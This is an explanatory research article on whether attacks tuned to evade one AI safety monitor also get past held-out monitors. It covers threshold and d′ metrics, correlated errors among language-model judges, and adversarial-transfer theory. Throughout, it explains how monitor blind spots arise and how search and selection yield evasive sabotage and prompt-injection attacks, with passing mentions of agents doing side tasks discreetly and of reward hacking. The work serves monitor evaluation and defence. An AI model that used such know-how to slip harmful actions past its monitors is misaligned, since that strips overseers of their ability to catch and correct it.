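# Do Attacks on AI Safety Monitors Transfer to Unseen Monitors, and What Does That Mean for Fixed Benchmarks?

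## Monitors, attacks and how transfer is measured

An AI monitor is a model or classifier that reads another AI system's inputs, outputs, actions or internal activations and flags what looks harmful. Developers use monitors mainly to watch AI agents, which are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, editing files and calling other software. Agents do far more than people have time to check, so a monitor checks their work first and people review what it flags. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) say that monitors, often built from a developer's own internal models, are now the main way AI companies oversee the agents they run internally.

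Developers cannot wait for real sabotage to find out whether a monitor works, so they test it on attacks, which are examples of harmful behaviour that the monitor should flag, often made hard to notice. GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* describes how OpenAI and Anthropic construct transcripts containing the kind of harmful actions a misaligned model might take, then check whether their monitors flag them. People who want hard attacks often develop them against one or a few monitors and keep the ones that get through. These attacks transfer if they also get past monitors that weren't used to develop them. Whether they do determines how much we can learn about a new monitor from its score on an old set of attacks.

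### Kinds of monitor

The most familiar kind of monitor is a language model that reads the whole record of an agent's run and then gives a verdict. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, built a prototype test called SHUSHCAST that uses this kind of monitor. An agent receives a main task and a side task that it should complete discreetly. The monitor sees the main task, the transcript and an instruction on what to look for, but not the side task. It returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the run is to deserve a flag. Reading everything at once lets the monitor judge each step in light of the others, but also gives it more to overlook. METR saw mid-strength monitors miss side tasks more often when the main task, and so the transcript, was long. GovAI calls monitoring "offline" when it reviews actions after the agent has carried them out.

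A monitor that judges each step can stop an action before it happens. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes one that guards the company's coding agent. A separate copy of a Claude model examines the riskier actions, such as shell commands and web requests, and allows or blocks each one. It sees only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to approve an action. Two monitors built on the same model can therefore be given quite different inputs, which matters for transfer because an attack can mislead a monitor only through its input.

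Small safety classifiers are cheaper to run. In *AutoMonitor-Bench*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with about four billion parameters, on 153,581 labelled examples to classify text as misbehaviour or not. Such a classifier learns what counts as harm from its training examples, and this one improved mostly on misbehaviour that resembled them.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input a model's internal activations, the numbers the model computes as it works, rather than text. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports probes that detect, in real time, an internal signal accompanying reward hacking, which is cheating to earn a reward without doing the task as intended. But a probe is fitted to one model's activations, so developers usually have to train a new one when the model changes.

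Companies also combine these kinds of monitors in layers. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes at the bottom, then a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation, with people responding at the end. The catch rate of one layer is a poor measure of how well the whole stack works. GovAI makes this criticism of Anthropic's offline monitoring, because the company reports how often monitors flag synthetic attacks but not how many of those flags pass the later filters and reach a human reviewer.

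### Thresholds and error rates

Most monitors give each example a suspicion score, and a threshold turns the score into a decision: the monitor flags anything above it. The catch rate is the share of attacks that the monitor flags, and the miss rate is the share that it does not, so the two add up to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless examples that it flags. In terms of counts:

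miss rate = missed attacks ÷ all attacks

false-positive rate = flagged harmless examples ÷ all harmless examples

Lowering the threshold can raise the catch rate and the false-positive rate but never lower them. A monitor that flags everything has a perfect catch rate but is useless, so a catch rate is informative only alongside a false-positive rate. Comparing two monitors' catch rates is fair only when both flag the same share of harmless examples.

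METR sets the threshold separately for each pairing of agent and monitor, so that the monitor flags 5% of innocent runs, meaning runs in which the agent did only its main task. The resulting thresholds can be far from the 0.5 one might guess. For one pairing with GPT-5 as the monitor, the threshold was 0.12, so a score of 0.2 would have counted as an alarm, even though a score that low seems to mean the run was probably fine.

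This adjustment requires monitors that output scores. Yang and colleagues asked 22 language models for a plain yes or no on the same 3,010 examples, half of them misbehaviour and half benign, and found miss rates from under 10% to about 70%. Across most of the models, fewer misses went with more false alarms, so some of the spread in miss rates reflects how readily each model flags an example. Because the answers are only yes or no, there is no threshold that can be adjusted to make the false alarm rates match.

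A monitor's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold also changes when the traffic changes. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) tested two versions of AlignmentCheck, a released monitor, on two benchmarks. With its built-in decision rule, one version flagged 3.8% of harmless runs on the first benchmark and 31.3% on the second. If 2% of runs were attacks, about a third of its alerts would be real on the first benchmark and about one in twenty on the second. Anyone who uses a monitor on a new benchmark therefore has to set the threshold again, using harmless examples from the same source as the attacks.

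### d′, a measure that allows for the threshold

Published results often come at false-positive rates that do not match. Signal detection theory, the branch of statistics that deals with telling signals from noise, offers a way to compare them anyway, called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(catch rate) − z(false-positive rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64. The formula assumes that the monitor's scores for harmful and harmless examples each follow a normal distribution, with the same variance. Under that assumption, d′ is the distance between the two groups' average scores, measured in standard deviations, and it does not depend on the threshold. At a 5% false-positive rate, a d′ of 2 corresponds to a catch rate of 64%, and a d′ of 3 corresponds to 91%.

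Anthropic's figures for auto mode show why this is useful. The monitor first runs a quick filter that leans towards blocking, then a slower stage that reasons about whatever the filter stopped. Anthropic measured false positives on 10,000 real actions by its employees' agents. It measured misses on 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped what the user wanted, and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data where it should not go. The d′ values below are calculated from those rates.

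| | False-positive rate | Miss rate, real cases | d′ | Miss rate, synthetic | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 2.88 | 1.8% | 3.47 |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 3.61 | 5.7% | 4.23 |

The second stage makes the monitor miss more real cases, but it raises d′ on both sets. If the quick filter alone were set to a 0.4% false positive rate, its d′ of 2.88 implies that it would catch only about 59% of real cases, compared with 83% for the two stages together.

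The comparison assumes that the scores of harmful and harmless actions have equal variance, but harmful scores probably vary more because attacks range from blatant to nearly invisible. The same monitor would then have a higher d′ at strict thresholds than at lax ones. This could explain the whole gap in the table only if harmful scores were more than twice as spread out as harmless ones, so some of the improvement is likely real. However, the 17% is based on only about nine missed actions. d′ also assumes that scores form a bell curve, which they don't when many fall on one value. Language models tend to give round numbers, and some of METR's weaker monitors gave exactly 0.0 to runs that contained a side task. When the catch rate is exactly 0% or 100%, d′ has no finite value. If the raw scores are available, comparing catch rates at the same false-positive rate is safer.

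### Measuring transfer

A development monitor is one whose feedback was used to build or select the attacks. Papers also call it a proxy or a surrogate. A held-out monitor gave no feedback while the attacks were being built. An adaptive attack is developed against the monitor being tested, so it involves no transfer. A fixed, or static, benchmark is a set of attacks and harmless examples that stays the same while the monitors tested on it change. The 3,010 examples of Yang and colleagues are one such benchmark.

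In the literature, "held-out" can describe either a monitor or a set of attacks. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a test with held-out attacks. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened its monitor, and Apollo then tested the new version on further attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets combined fell from 12% to 7%. This is evidence that the changes also helped against attacks Anthropic had not worked from, but not evidence about whether attacks tuned on one monitor get past another.

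To measure that, an experimenter needs attacks in two versions, untuned and tuned, and has to run both on both monitors. The untuned versions pursue the same harmful ends but owe nothing to any monitor's feedback. Transfer is then the rise in the held-out monitor's miss rate as a share of the rise in the development monitor's:

transfer = (held-out misses, tuned − held-out misses, untuned) ÷ (development misses, tuned − development misses, untuned)

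In an invented example, both monitors are set to a 5% false-positive rate. The development monitor misses 5% of the untuned attacks and 45% of the tuned ones, a rise of 40 points. The held-out monitor, which was not used for tuning, misses 5% of the untuned attacks and 25% of the tuned ones, a rise of 20 points. Transfer is 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, so half of the gain from tuning carries over to the held-out monitor. A transfer of 0 would mean that tuning gave no gain on the held-out monitor, and 1 would mean that the gain was the same on both.

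Half of the attack's effect transfers when measured by miss rates, but about 64% transfers when measured by d′, which falls from 3.29 to 1.77 for the development monitor and from 3.29 to 2.32 for the held-out monitor. Both figures are correct, since miss rates measure how many attacks get through and d′ measures how far the scores moved. Studies that report different measures should therefore not be compared.

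### How the figure misleads

The most common gap is a missing untuned baseline, which is the held-out monitor's miss rate on attacks that weren't tuned. Suppose a paper reports only that a held-out monitor missed 25% of the tuned attacks. In the example above, that meant substantial transfer, but a weak monitor might also have missed 25% of the untuned attacks, in which case nothing transferred. Weak monitors do miss things that nobody has tried to hide. METR found that GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo sometimes failed to notice suspicious behaviour in a transcript.

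A low success rate also has to be compared with a baseline. Anthropic commissioned the firm Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios of prompt injection, in which instructions planted in material that an agent reads try to hijack it. The attacks had been optimised against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7. None of 720 attempts succeeded against the newer Claude models with auto mode on. This is weak evidence that the monitor stops such attacks, because with auto mode off they succeeded against the company's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average, so the monitor had almost nothing to stop. The announcement doesn't give success rates for Opus 4.7 or for untuned attacks, and both are needed to calculate a transfer figure.

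Unmatched thresholds can make attacks appear to transfer when they don't. If the assumption behind d′ holds, a monitor that misses 5% of untuned attacks at a 5% false-positive rate would miss about 24% of the same attacks at a 0.5% rate. An experimenter who measured the untuned baseline at the looser setting and ran the tuned attacks at the stricter one would see misses on the held-out monitor rise by 19 points. Compared with the 40-point rise in the example, that would look like transfer of nearly one half, even though the tuning had no effect on the held-out monitor. Even a careful experimenter could make this mistake, since a threshold copied from one benchmark to another can drift as far as AlignmentCheck's did.

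Tuned attacks that are more difficult for any reader to judge are harder to deal with. Selecting the examples a development monitor misses will pick out some that exploit a quirk of that monitor and others whose transcripts contain very little evidence of harm. Both kinds raise the held-out monitor's miss rate. METR noticed that the runs its stronger monitors missed tended to be ones that people would probably struggle with too, for instance because a single subtle action was enough to complete the side task. In some of those cases, METR doubts that even a very capable monitor could reasonably be expected to catch the agent. But the strongest monitors also missed some runs that METR thought a person would have found suspicious, so thin evidence does not explain every miss.

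If two monitors share a blind spot, a monitor of another design may cover it. If the transcript does not contain the evidence, a better monitor reading the same transcript will not help, and the developer needs one that can also see something more, such as the agent's reasoning. Careful human readers can help distinguish the two cases. If they also miss far more of the tuned attacks than of the untuned ones, much of the apparent transfer comes from the tuned attacks being harder for any reader to catch. An experimenter should also check that the tuned attacks still do harm, since tuning can weaken an attack until there is nothing left to flag. METR guards against this by counting a run as uncaught only if the agent completed the side task.

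### Why held-out monitors matter

When someone builds a benchmark this year, the monitor that a developer will rely on next year does not exist yet. Sometimes a monitor is replaced within weeks. Trajectory Labs also tested OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, together with its reviewer of agent actions, in the versions available on July 17, 2026. When Anthropic published the results on August 7, it noted that OpenAI had released a new version of the reviewer the week before, which could change the results. Developers who build monitors from their own latest models will tend to replace them as those models improve, and METR found that more capable monitors catch more of what a given agent tries to do discreetly.

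The attacks in a fixed benchmark cannot have been tuned against a monitor built later. If the advantage they gained from tuning transfers fully, the benchmark will test new monitors about as severely as it tested the old ones. If little of it transfers, new monitors will score better on the benchmark even when new attacks tuned against them would succeed as often as before.

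## Theory: why an attack found on one model can work on another

An attack found on one monitor can get past another for two reasons. The experimenter may have searched for changes that lower the first monitor's suspicion score, and the same changes may also lower the second monitor's score. Or the experimenter may have selected attacks that the first monitor missed, without changing them. Those get past the second monitor to the extent that the two monitors make the same mistakes. A project can use both methods. The theory of search comes from research on image classifiers, and the theory of selection comes from the statistics of correlated errors.

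### Attacks found by search

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, found that they could make a neural network misclassify any image they tried by changing it so slightly that a person would hardly notice. Many of the altered images also fooled networks with a different number of layers, and networks trained on a separate half of the data, though few carried over between some pairs of networks. Szegedy and colleagues concluded that overfitting by a single network could not explain these shared errors, and that the errors were somehow connected to the data.

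In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) explained transfer geometrically. A classifier's decision boundary separates the inputs it puts in one class from those it puts in another, and an altered image transfers if it ends up on the wrong side of both models' boundaries. For the average handwritten digit, they found 44 mutually perpendicular directions of change that fooled one simple network, and about 25 of these also fooled a second. For a pair of convolutional networks, which are designed for images, the figures were 15 and 2. They also found that different models' boundaries were close together. In the direction of an attack, the first network's boundary was on average 1.64 units from the original digit, and the second network's was only 0.32 units from the first. The attacks moved the digit by 5 units, and an attack that goes well past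 one boundary will usually cross the other.

However, two models can both be easy to fool without being fooled by the same attacks. Tramèr and colleagues built a version of the digit dataset on which attacks did not transfer between a linear and a quadratic classifier. Transfer must therefore depend on something about the data and the models that brings their decision boundaries close together.

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, proposed that this something is a set of fragile patterns in the data. They call a feature useful if it correlates with the correct label, and robust if it still does after an adversary has changed the input as much as the rules allow. With a label y of +1 or −1 and a feature value f(x), that is:

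useful: the average of y·f(x) is above 0

robust: the average of the lowest y·f(x + δ) that any permitted change δ can produce is also above 0

Ordinary training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns useful features whether or not they are robust. Two models trained on similar data learn many of the same fragile features, so an attack that flips them fools both models.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues altered photographs so that one network misclassified them, relabelled each photograph with the wrong class the network had given it, and trained new networks on the result. To a person, the new labels look wrong. Yet when they picked the wrong classes at random, a network trained this way still classified 63% of ordinary test photographs correctly, in a dataset with ten classes, so the alterations must have carried real information about the classes. They also trained five network designs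 on data of this kind, and the designs that learned most from it were the ones most often fooled by attacks made on the original network.

Some attacks exploit a quirk of one model rather than features that models share. Ilyas and colleagues cite Preetum Nakkiran, who constructed alterations that do not transfer and are no use for training a good classifier. Similarly, a monitor may learn that sabotage usually comes with certain surface signs, because it does in the training examples, and other monitors trained on similar examples will probably learn the same thing. The monitor will also have weaknesses that others don't share.

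Whether an attack transfers also depends on the input it started from. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, altered each of 1,000 digits in 100 ways to fool one network, then tried the results on 100 more networks that differed from it only in their random starting weights. For each altered digit, they calculated the share of networks it fooled. This share had a standard deviation of only 0.02 among alterations of the same digit, compared with 0.18 across all the altered digits. So the choice of digit mattered much more than the choice of alteration. They used a single method to find all the alterations, which may have made them more alike. But if monitors behave similarly, much of an attack's success on a held-out monitor will depend on the case it started from, which is one more reason to measure the untuned baseline.

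### How much of a small change carries over

*Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (Demontis, Melis and colleagues, 2018) derives how strongly an attack on one model should affect another when the change to the input is small. The derivation uses each model's loss, a number that rises as the model's output gets more wrong. When a monitor scores an attack, its loss rises as its suspicion score falls. The gradient of the loss points in the direction of the change to the input that raises the loss fastest, and its length is the rate of that rise. Here g₁ is the source model's gradient and g₂ is the target's.

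For a small change δ, the target's loss is close to a straight line, so

rise in the target's loss ≈ δ · g₂

The attacker can only see the source, and so takes a step of size ε along the source's gradient:

δ = ε g₁ ÷ ‖g₁‖

Putting the second line into the first gives

rise in the target's loss ≈ ε (g₁ · g₂) ÷ ‖g₁‖ = ε ‖g₂‖ cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. An attacker with access to the target would step along g₂ instead and raise the loss by ε‖g₂‖. The cosine is therefore the fraction of a direct attack's effect that survives the move from one model to the other. If ε is 1, the target's gradient has length 2 and the cosine is 0.3, the transferred attack raises the loss by 0.6 and the direct attack by 2.

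An attack with a larger step ε should transfer better, but the change will be more visible. A target with a small gradient should resist every attack, direct or transferred, because its output changes little when its input changes. The cosine between the two gradients depends on whether the models respond to the same things. Nothing transfers when the cosine is zero, and if it is negative, an attack that fools the source makes the target more likely to be right. In an image of 784 pixels, two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.04 in absolute value, so even a cosine of 0.3 would mean that the models had learned a good deal in common. Shared fragile features would produce such a cosine because they make both gradients point in similar directions.

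The source's own loss rises by ε‖g₁‖, so the transfer figure defined earlier, when measured by loss, comes to

transfer ≈ cos θ × ‖g₂‖ ÷ ‖g₁‖

Swapping the source and target models inverts the ratio but doesn't change the cosine. This answers an objection that Katzir and Elovici report to explanations based on similar boundaries, which is that similarity is symmetrical but transfer often works better in one direction than the other. Because of the ratio, transfer can also exceed 1 when the target is the more sensitive model. Transfer measured by misses can be quite different, because a rise in loss causes a miss only if it moves the score across the threshold. A blatant attack's suspicion score can fall a long way and the attack can still be flagged.

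Demontis and colleagues tested these predictions on several kinds of classifier, trained to tell 8s from 9s or to detect Android malware. As predicted, attacks transferred better between models whose gradients were more closely aligned. Within each kind of classifier, the more flexible version had larger gradients and was easier to fool. Attacks developed on flexible models also transferred less well. Retraining a flexible model on fresh data changes its loss a great deal, so an attack tuned on it fits the quirks of a single training run. By the same logic, attacks heavily tuned against a monitor with many quirks should transfer poorly.

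### Why transcripts fit the derivation badly

The derivation assumes a change small enough that the loss is almost linear. Even the smallest edit to a transcript replaces a whole word or command, and one word can reverse the meaning of a passage. This does not by itself rule out the theory, because the main findings held in the malware tests, where an app was a list of yes-or-no features and the attacks could only add whole features, up to 30 of them. But those classifiers mostly weighed a fixed list of 5,000 features. How a language model interprets one command depends on everything around it, so the effects of separate edits do not simply add up.

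Research on images also assumes that a slightly altered 8 is still an 8, but an edit to a transcript can remove the harm. The edits that preserve the harm therefore form an irregular set, and the gradient may not point toward any of them. Often there is also no original transcript to edit. An agent that retries a task may produce an entirely different run, with no sequence of small changes connecting it to the first.

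Many monitors write out their reasoning before giving a score, and the score can vary between readings of the same run, which makes a gradient hard to define. Some monitors, such as Anthropic's for auto mode, also read only part of a run. The derivation still holds in this case, because the target's gradient is zero for any text it does not read. If nine tenths of the source gradient's squared length lies in text the target cannot see, the cosine between the two gradients can be at most √0.1, or about 0.32.

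The central idea also holds without gradients. Suppose an experimenter tries many edits and records how much each one lowers two monitors' scores. If these drops follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, an edit that lowers the development monitor's score by k standard deviations more than the average edit will, on average, lower the held-out monitor's score by r × k standard deviations more than the average edit. The best of 100 edits is typically about 2.5 standard deviations better than average, so if r is 0.4, it would lower the held-out monitor's score by about one standard deviation more than the average edit. The correlation r takes the place of the cosine. Experimenters can estimate it for any two monitors that give scores, and it also applies to choosing among whole, unedited transcripts.

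### Attacks selected because a monitor missed them

Suppose an experimenter collects a pool of attacks, runs one monitor on it and keeps what the monitor misses. Let p₁ be the share of the pool that this monitor misses and p₂ the share that a second monitor misses. Count a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The misses then have standard deviations √(p₁(1−p₁)) and √(p₂(1−p₂)), and the usual definition of a correlation gives

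ρ = (P(both miss) − p₁p₂) ÷ √(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1−p₁)p₂(1−p₂))

Dividing by p₁ gives the share of the first monitor's misses that the second also misses. If each monitor misses 20% of the pool and ρ is 0.5, both miss 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12% of it. The second monitor then misses 60% of the attacks that the first one missed, compared with 20% if their errors were independent. Selecting the attacks that the first monitor missed thus triples the second monitor's miss rate, even though nobody has tuned any of the attacks.

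Two monitors' misses can be correlated without any shared defect, because some attacks are harder to catch than others. Suppose half the attacks in the pool are so blatant that neither monitor misses them, and each monitor independently misses 40% of the other half. Each monitor then misses 20% of the whole pool, and both miss the same attack 8% of the time, so ρ is 0.25. The second monitor would miss 40% of the attacks the first one misses because those all come from the harder half.

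### How alike language models' mistakes are

The formula needs a value for ρ. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, start from an older measure called error consistency. Two accurate models agree on most questions just by both being right, so the measure subtracts the agreement to be expected from independent models with the same accuracies, a₁ and a₂:

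expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1−a₁)(1−a₂)

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Agreement here means that both models are right or both are wrong. Two independent models that are each 90% accurate would agree on 82% of questions, so error consistency counts only agreement beyond that. For two equally accurate models, error consistency equals ρ. Goel and colleagues' own measure, CAPA, refines error consistency for multiple-choice questions by treating two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probabilities the models give to each option.

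They applied CAPA to 130 language models and two large collections of questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This trend held in all 14 subjects of one collection and in most tasks of the other. Similarity rose only slightly on the hardest questions, which suggests that the trend is not fully explained by strong models getting only those questions wrong.

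Some of the similarity between models seems to come from the later stages of training. Among models trained only to predict text, Falcon3 7B had a CAPA of 0.04 with a Llama model and 0.02 with a Mistral model. Among the versions trained to follow instructions, these rose to 0.17 and 0.16. Goel and colleagues suggest that this is because developers use similar instruction data. Prompted monitors are nearly always instruction-tuned models, so they would share this similarity.

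*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. The average was 60% among 71 models on one leaderboard, where chance would give 33%, and 42% among 349 models on another, where chance would give 13%. In a regression on the larger set, agreement was 6.6 percentage points higher for models from the same company and 7.6 points higher for models with the same base architecture. When both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, agreement was about 5 points higher on the larger leaderboard and 13.5 points higher on the smaller one.

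These figures leave out how often both models are wrong, so they are not values of ρ. A monitor that misses an attack can be wrong in only one way, so the equivalent figure for two monitors would always be 100%. Kim and colleagues show that models from different companies share particular misconceptions, which makes it less likely that difficulty alone explains their common errors.

Three papers measure how strongly errors correlate among language models used as judges, a task closer to monitoring than answering exam questions is. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.39 among nine judges. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of items, which would be expected on less than one item in the whole test if their errors were independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a lower average of 0.21 among ten open-weight judges. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used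 language models to check product data, found a correlation of 0.53 for pairs from the same model family and 0.34 for pairs from different families. The last column below applies the formula to these correlations for two judges that are each wrong 20% of the time.

| Source | Judges compared | Error correlation | Share of one judge's errors that another repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent errors | | 0 | 20% |
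| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | Ten open-weight judges | 0.21 | 36% |
| *SynthAVE* | Different families | 0.34 | 47% |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine judges | 0.39 | 51% |
| *SynthAVE* | Same family | 0.53 | 62% |

Switching to another company's model therefore reduces the overlap in errors, but much of it remains. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* reached a similar conclusion. Two judges that differed only in their random training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, and pairs of different models still averaged 0.24. All of these numbers describe mistakes on ordinary material, and attacks meant to look harmless could produce more overlap or less.

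### Monitors looking for sabotage

Jha (2026) measured agreement between monitors on actual attacks in *Decorrelation Is Not Complementarity*. Jha ran 24 open-weight models on 1,375 programs, 172 of which contained a deliberate backdoor, and correlated the models' suspicion scores on the backdoored programs. Better monitors agreed more with the rest. The average correlation was 0.04 among pairs in the weakest quarter and 0.29 among pairs in the strongest quarter.

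Jha then split this agreement in two. He modelled a monitor's score on an attack as

score = λ × detectability of the attack + the monitor's own error

where λ is how closely the monitor tracks detectability, which he estimated from the average score given by the other monitors. Nearly all of the rise in agreement came from the detectability part. The part due to shared error stayed flat as monitors improved. On this account, weak monitors disagree because each goes wrong in its own way, while strong monitors agree because they are getting better at the same thing, and the attacks they still miss together are the ones with the least to find.

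This is hard to reconcile with Goel and colleagues, who found that mistakes converge and that difficulty explains little of the convergence. The results may differ because of the task or because of how Jha estimated detectability. When he estimated it from one half of the monitors and tested the other half, the detectability result held, but the result for shared error changed sign between the halves, so his evidence that shared error stays flat is weak. His largest monitors also had only 32 billion parameters. Both accounts predict that a new monitor will have a high miss rate on an old set of attacks, but shared misconceptions and missing evidence need different remedies.

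Whether an attack transfers may depend more on what a monitor judges than on which company trained it. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares content monitors, which judge the content of a conversation, with action monitors, which judge what the agent does. On prompt injection, content monitors ranked a random harmful run above a random harmless one 52% of the time, where chance is 50%, and action monitors did so 99% of the time. In the harmless runs, the agent received the same planted instruction but refused it, so the incoming text was much the same in both classes and only the agent's behaviour distinguished them. An attack chosen because a content monitor missed it should therefore have little advantage against an action monitor.

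### What combining monitors gains

The correlation that helps attacks transfer also limits what a developer gains from running two monitors. If an alarm from either one counts, the pair misses only what both miss. In the example with ρ at 0.5, that is 12% of attacks, compared with 20% for one monitor and 4% for two independent ones. The pair also raises more false alarms, however. A developer can avoid that by averaging the two scores and setting a new threshold. If the monitors are equally good and their scores have correlation r within the harmful examples and within the harmless ones, averaging gives

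d′ of the pair = d′ of one monitor × √(2 ÷ (1 + r))

At a 5% false-positive rate, a monitor with a d′ of 2 has a catch rate of 64%. Averaging its scores with those of an equally good, independent monitor would raise that to 88%. If the two monitors' errors were correlated at r = 0.5, the catch rate would rise only to 75%.

Each additional monitor adds less than the one before. Under a standard approximation, n judges with average error correlation ρ are equivalent to n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent judges, which can never exceed 1 ÷ ρ. The nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are therefore equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges were equivalent to only about two on questions of whether one sentence follows from another. *RoPoLL* (2026) found diminishing returns after about three judges. Its correlations of 0.49 to 0.71 are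 between the judges' scores rather than their errors, so they also include agreement on correct verdicts.

Combining judges or monitors can still help. The *SynthAVE* panel of 21 judge configurations was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes, but it outperformed each of its members. Jha describes a study by Koran and colleagues (2026) that built twelve monitors from GPT-4.1-mini by varying the prompt and the fine-tuning. About 95% of the diverse groups of five beat a single call to the larger GPT-4.1 at roughly the same cost. The best diverse group of three improved performance 2.4 times as much as three copies of one monitor did. But the groups of five did not consistently beat a single monitor built on the much stronger GPT-5.1.

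In Jha's pool, combining monitors helped less as the individual monitors improved, and no panel he chose for low correlation beat the best single monitor on new data. Mixing models with different pretraining origins brought no measurable improvement once he had matched them for skill. These results are consistent with the family effect among judges, because low correlation helps only when the monitors are also good. Jha's monitors ranged from worse than chance to strong, and when a poor monitor disagrees with a good one, the poor one is usually wrong. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* improved its panels by replacing some of the most accurate judges, which duplicated one another, with judges ranked between 15th and 32nd. On that task, the lower-ranked judges still added useful information.

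### Fewer misses, but more alike

In the formula for selected attacks, a newer and better monitor has a lower p₂ because it misses fewer attacks. If Goel and colleagues' trend extends to monitors, it also has a higher ρ, because its misses are more similar to those of other good monitors. These two changes push its score on an old set of attacks in opposite directions.

Suppose a benchmark consists of the 20% of a pool that a development monitor missed. A second monitor that also misses 20% of the pool, and whose ρ with the development monitor is 0.2, will miss 36% of the benchmark. A third monitor that misses only 10% of the pool, but whose ρ with the development monitor is 0.4, will miss 34% of the benchmark. The second and third monitors perform almost equally on the benchmark, even though the third makes half as many mistakes on the pool. If its ρ were also 0.2, the third monitor would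 miss 22% of the benchmark.

Two monitors cannot both miss more attacks than the better one misses alone. A new monitor therefore misses at most p₂ ÷ p₁ of the benchmark, where p₁ and p₂ are the shares of the pool that the old and new monitors miss. If the old monitor misses 20% of the pool and the new one misses 2%, the new one can miss no more than 10% of the benchmark, however closely its mistakes follow the old monitor's. With the measured correlations, mostly between 0.2 and 0.5, the benchmark could understate progress for a while, but not indefinitely if monitors keep improving.

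That ceiling applies only to attacks already in the pool. Search produces new attacks, and a monitor's miss rate on the untuned pool doesn't limit how many of those it will miss. Their success depends on how sensitive the new monitor is and how much it relies on the same cues as the old one. A more accurate monitor isn't necessarily less sensitive or less reliant on those cues, because ordinary training, as Ilyas and colleagues describe it, picks up any cue that predicts the label, even a fragile one.

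## Transfer experiments on image classifiers and language models

In most transfer experiments, the experimenter builds attacks on each of several models and tests every set of attacks on every model. The results form a square table, with a row for each source (the model used to build the attacks) and a column for each target (the model the attacks are tested on). The diagonal cells, where source and target are the same model, measure adaptive attacks, and all the other cells measure transfer to a held-out model. A row shows how well attacks built on one source transfer, and a column shows how often attacks built on other models fool one target.

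### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

In *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2016) ran this design on five networks that sort photographs into the 1,000 categories of ImageNet, a standard dataset. They used 100 photographs that all five networks classified correctly, so every network's untuned error rate was zero and the transfer figure defined earlier is the target's error rate divided by the source's. The table gives the percentage of altered photographs that each target misclassified.

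| Source | ResNet-152 | ResNet-101 | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 100 | 87 | 82 | 81 | 89 |
| ResNet-101 | 81 | 100 | 79 | 79 | 88 |
| ResNet-50 | 77 | 80 | 100 | 79 | 82 |
| VGG-16 | 78 | 83 | 83 | 100 | 95 |
| GoogLeNet | 61 | 62 | 66 | 81 | 100 |

Transfer rates ranged from 61% to 95%. Each rate comes from 100 photographs, so a rate near 80% has a standard error of about 4 points, and small differences could be noise. GoogLeNet was the worst source of attacks and the easiest target. Its attacks fooled the other networks 68% of the time on average, while theirs fooled it 89% of the time. The direction tested therefore matters: GoogLeNet's attacks fooled ResNet-152 61% of the time, but ResNet-152's attacks fooled GoogLeNet 89% of the time. Transfer also depended on the particular pair of networks. GoogLeNet's attacks worked much better on VGG-16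 than on the ResNets, although attacks from other sources fooled VGG-16 no more often than they fooled the ResNets. Sharing a design brought no clear advantage, since attacks built on one ResNet worked about as well on VGG-16 and GoogLeNet as on the other ResNets.

In that experiment, any of the 999 wrong labels counted as a success. Liu and colleagues also tried to make the networks output one particular wrong label, which they chose in advance to be far in meaning from the right one. The source network output the chosen label every time, while the other networks did so between 0% and 4% of the time.

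Both results depended on how the experiment was set up. Very slight changes to a photograph fooled the source model but transferred poorly, and the figures in the table come from much larger changes. Random noise transferred far less well, so the size of a change was not enough on its own to make it transfer. The networks' decision boundaries lay close together, so large changes crossed several at once. The small-change formula would have predicted almost no transfer, because the networks' gradients were almost perpendicular.

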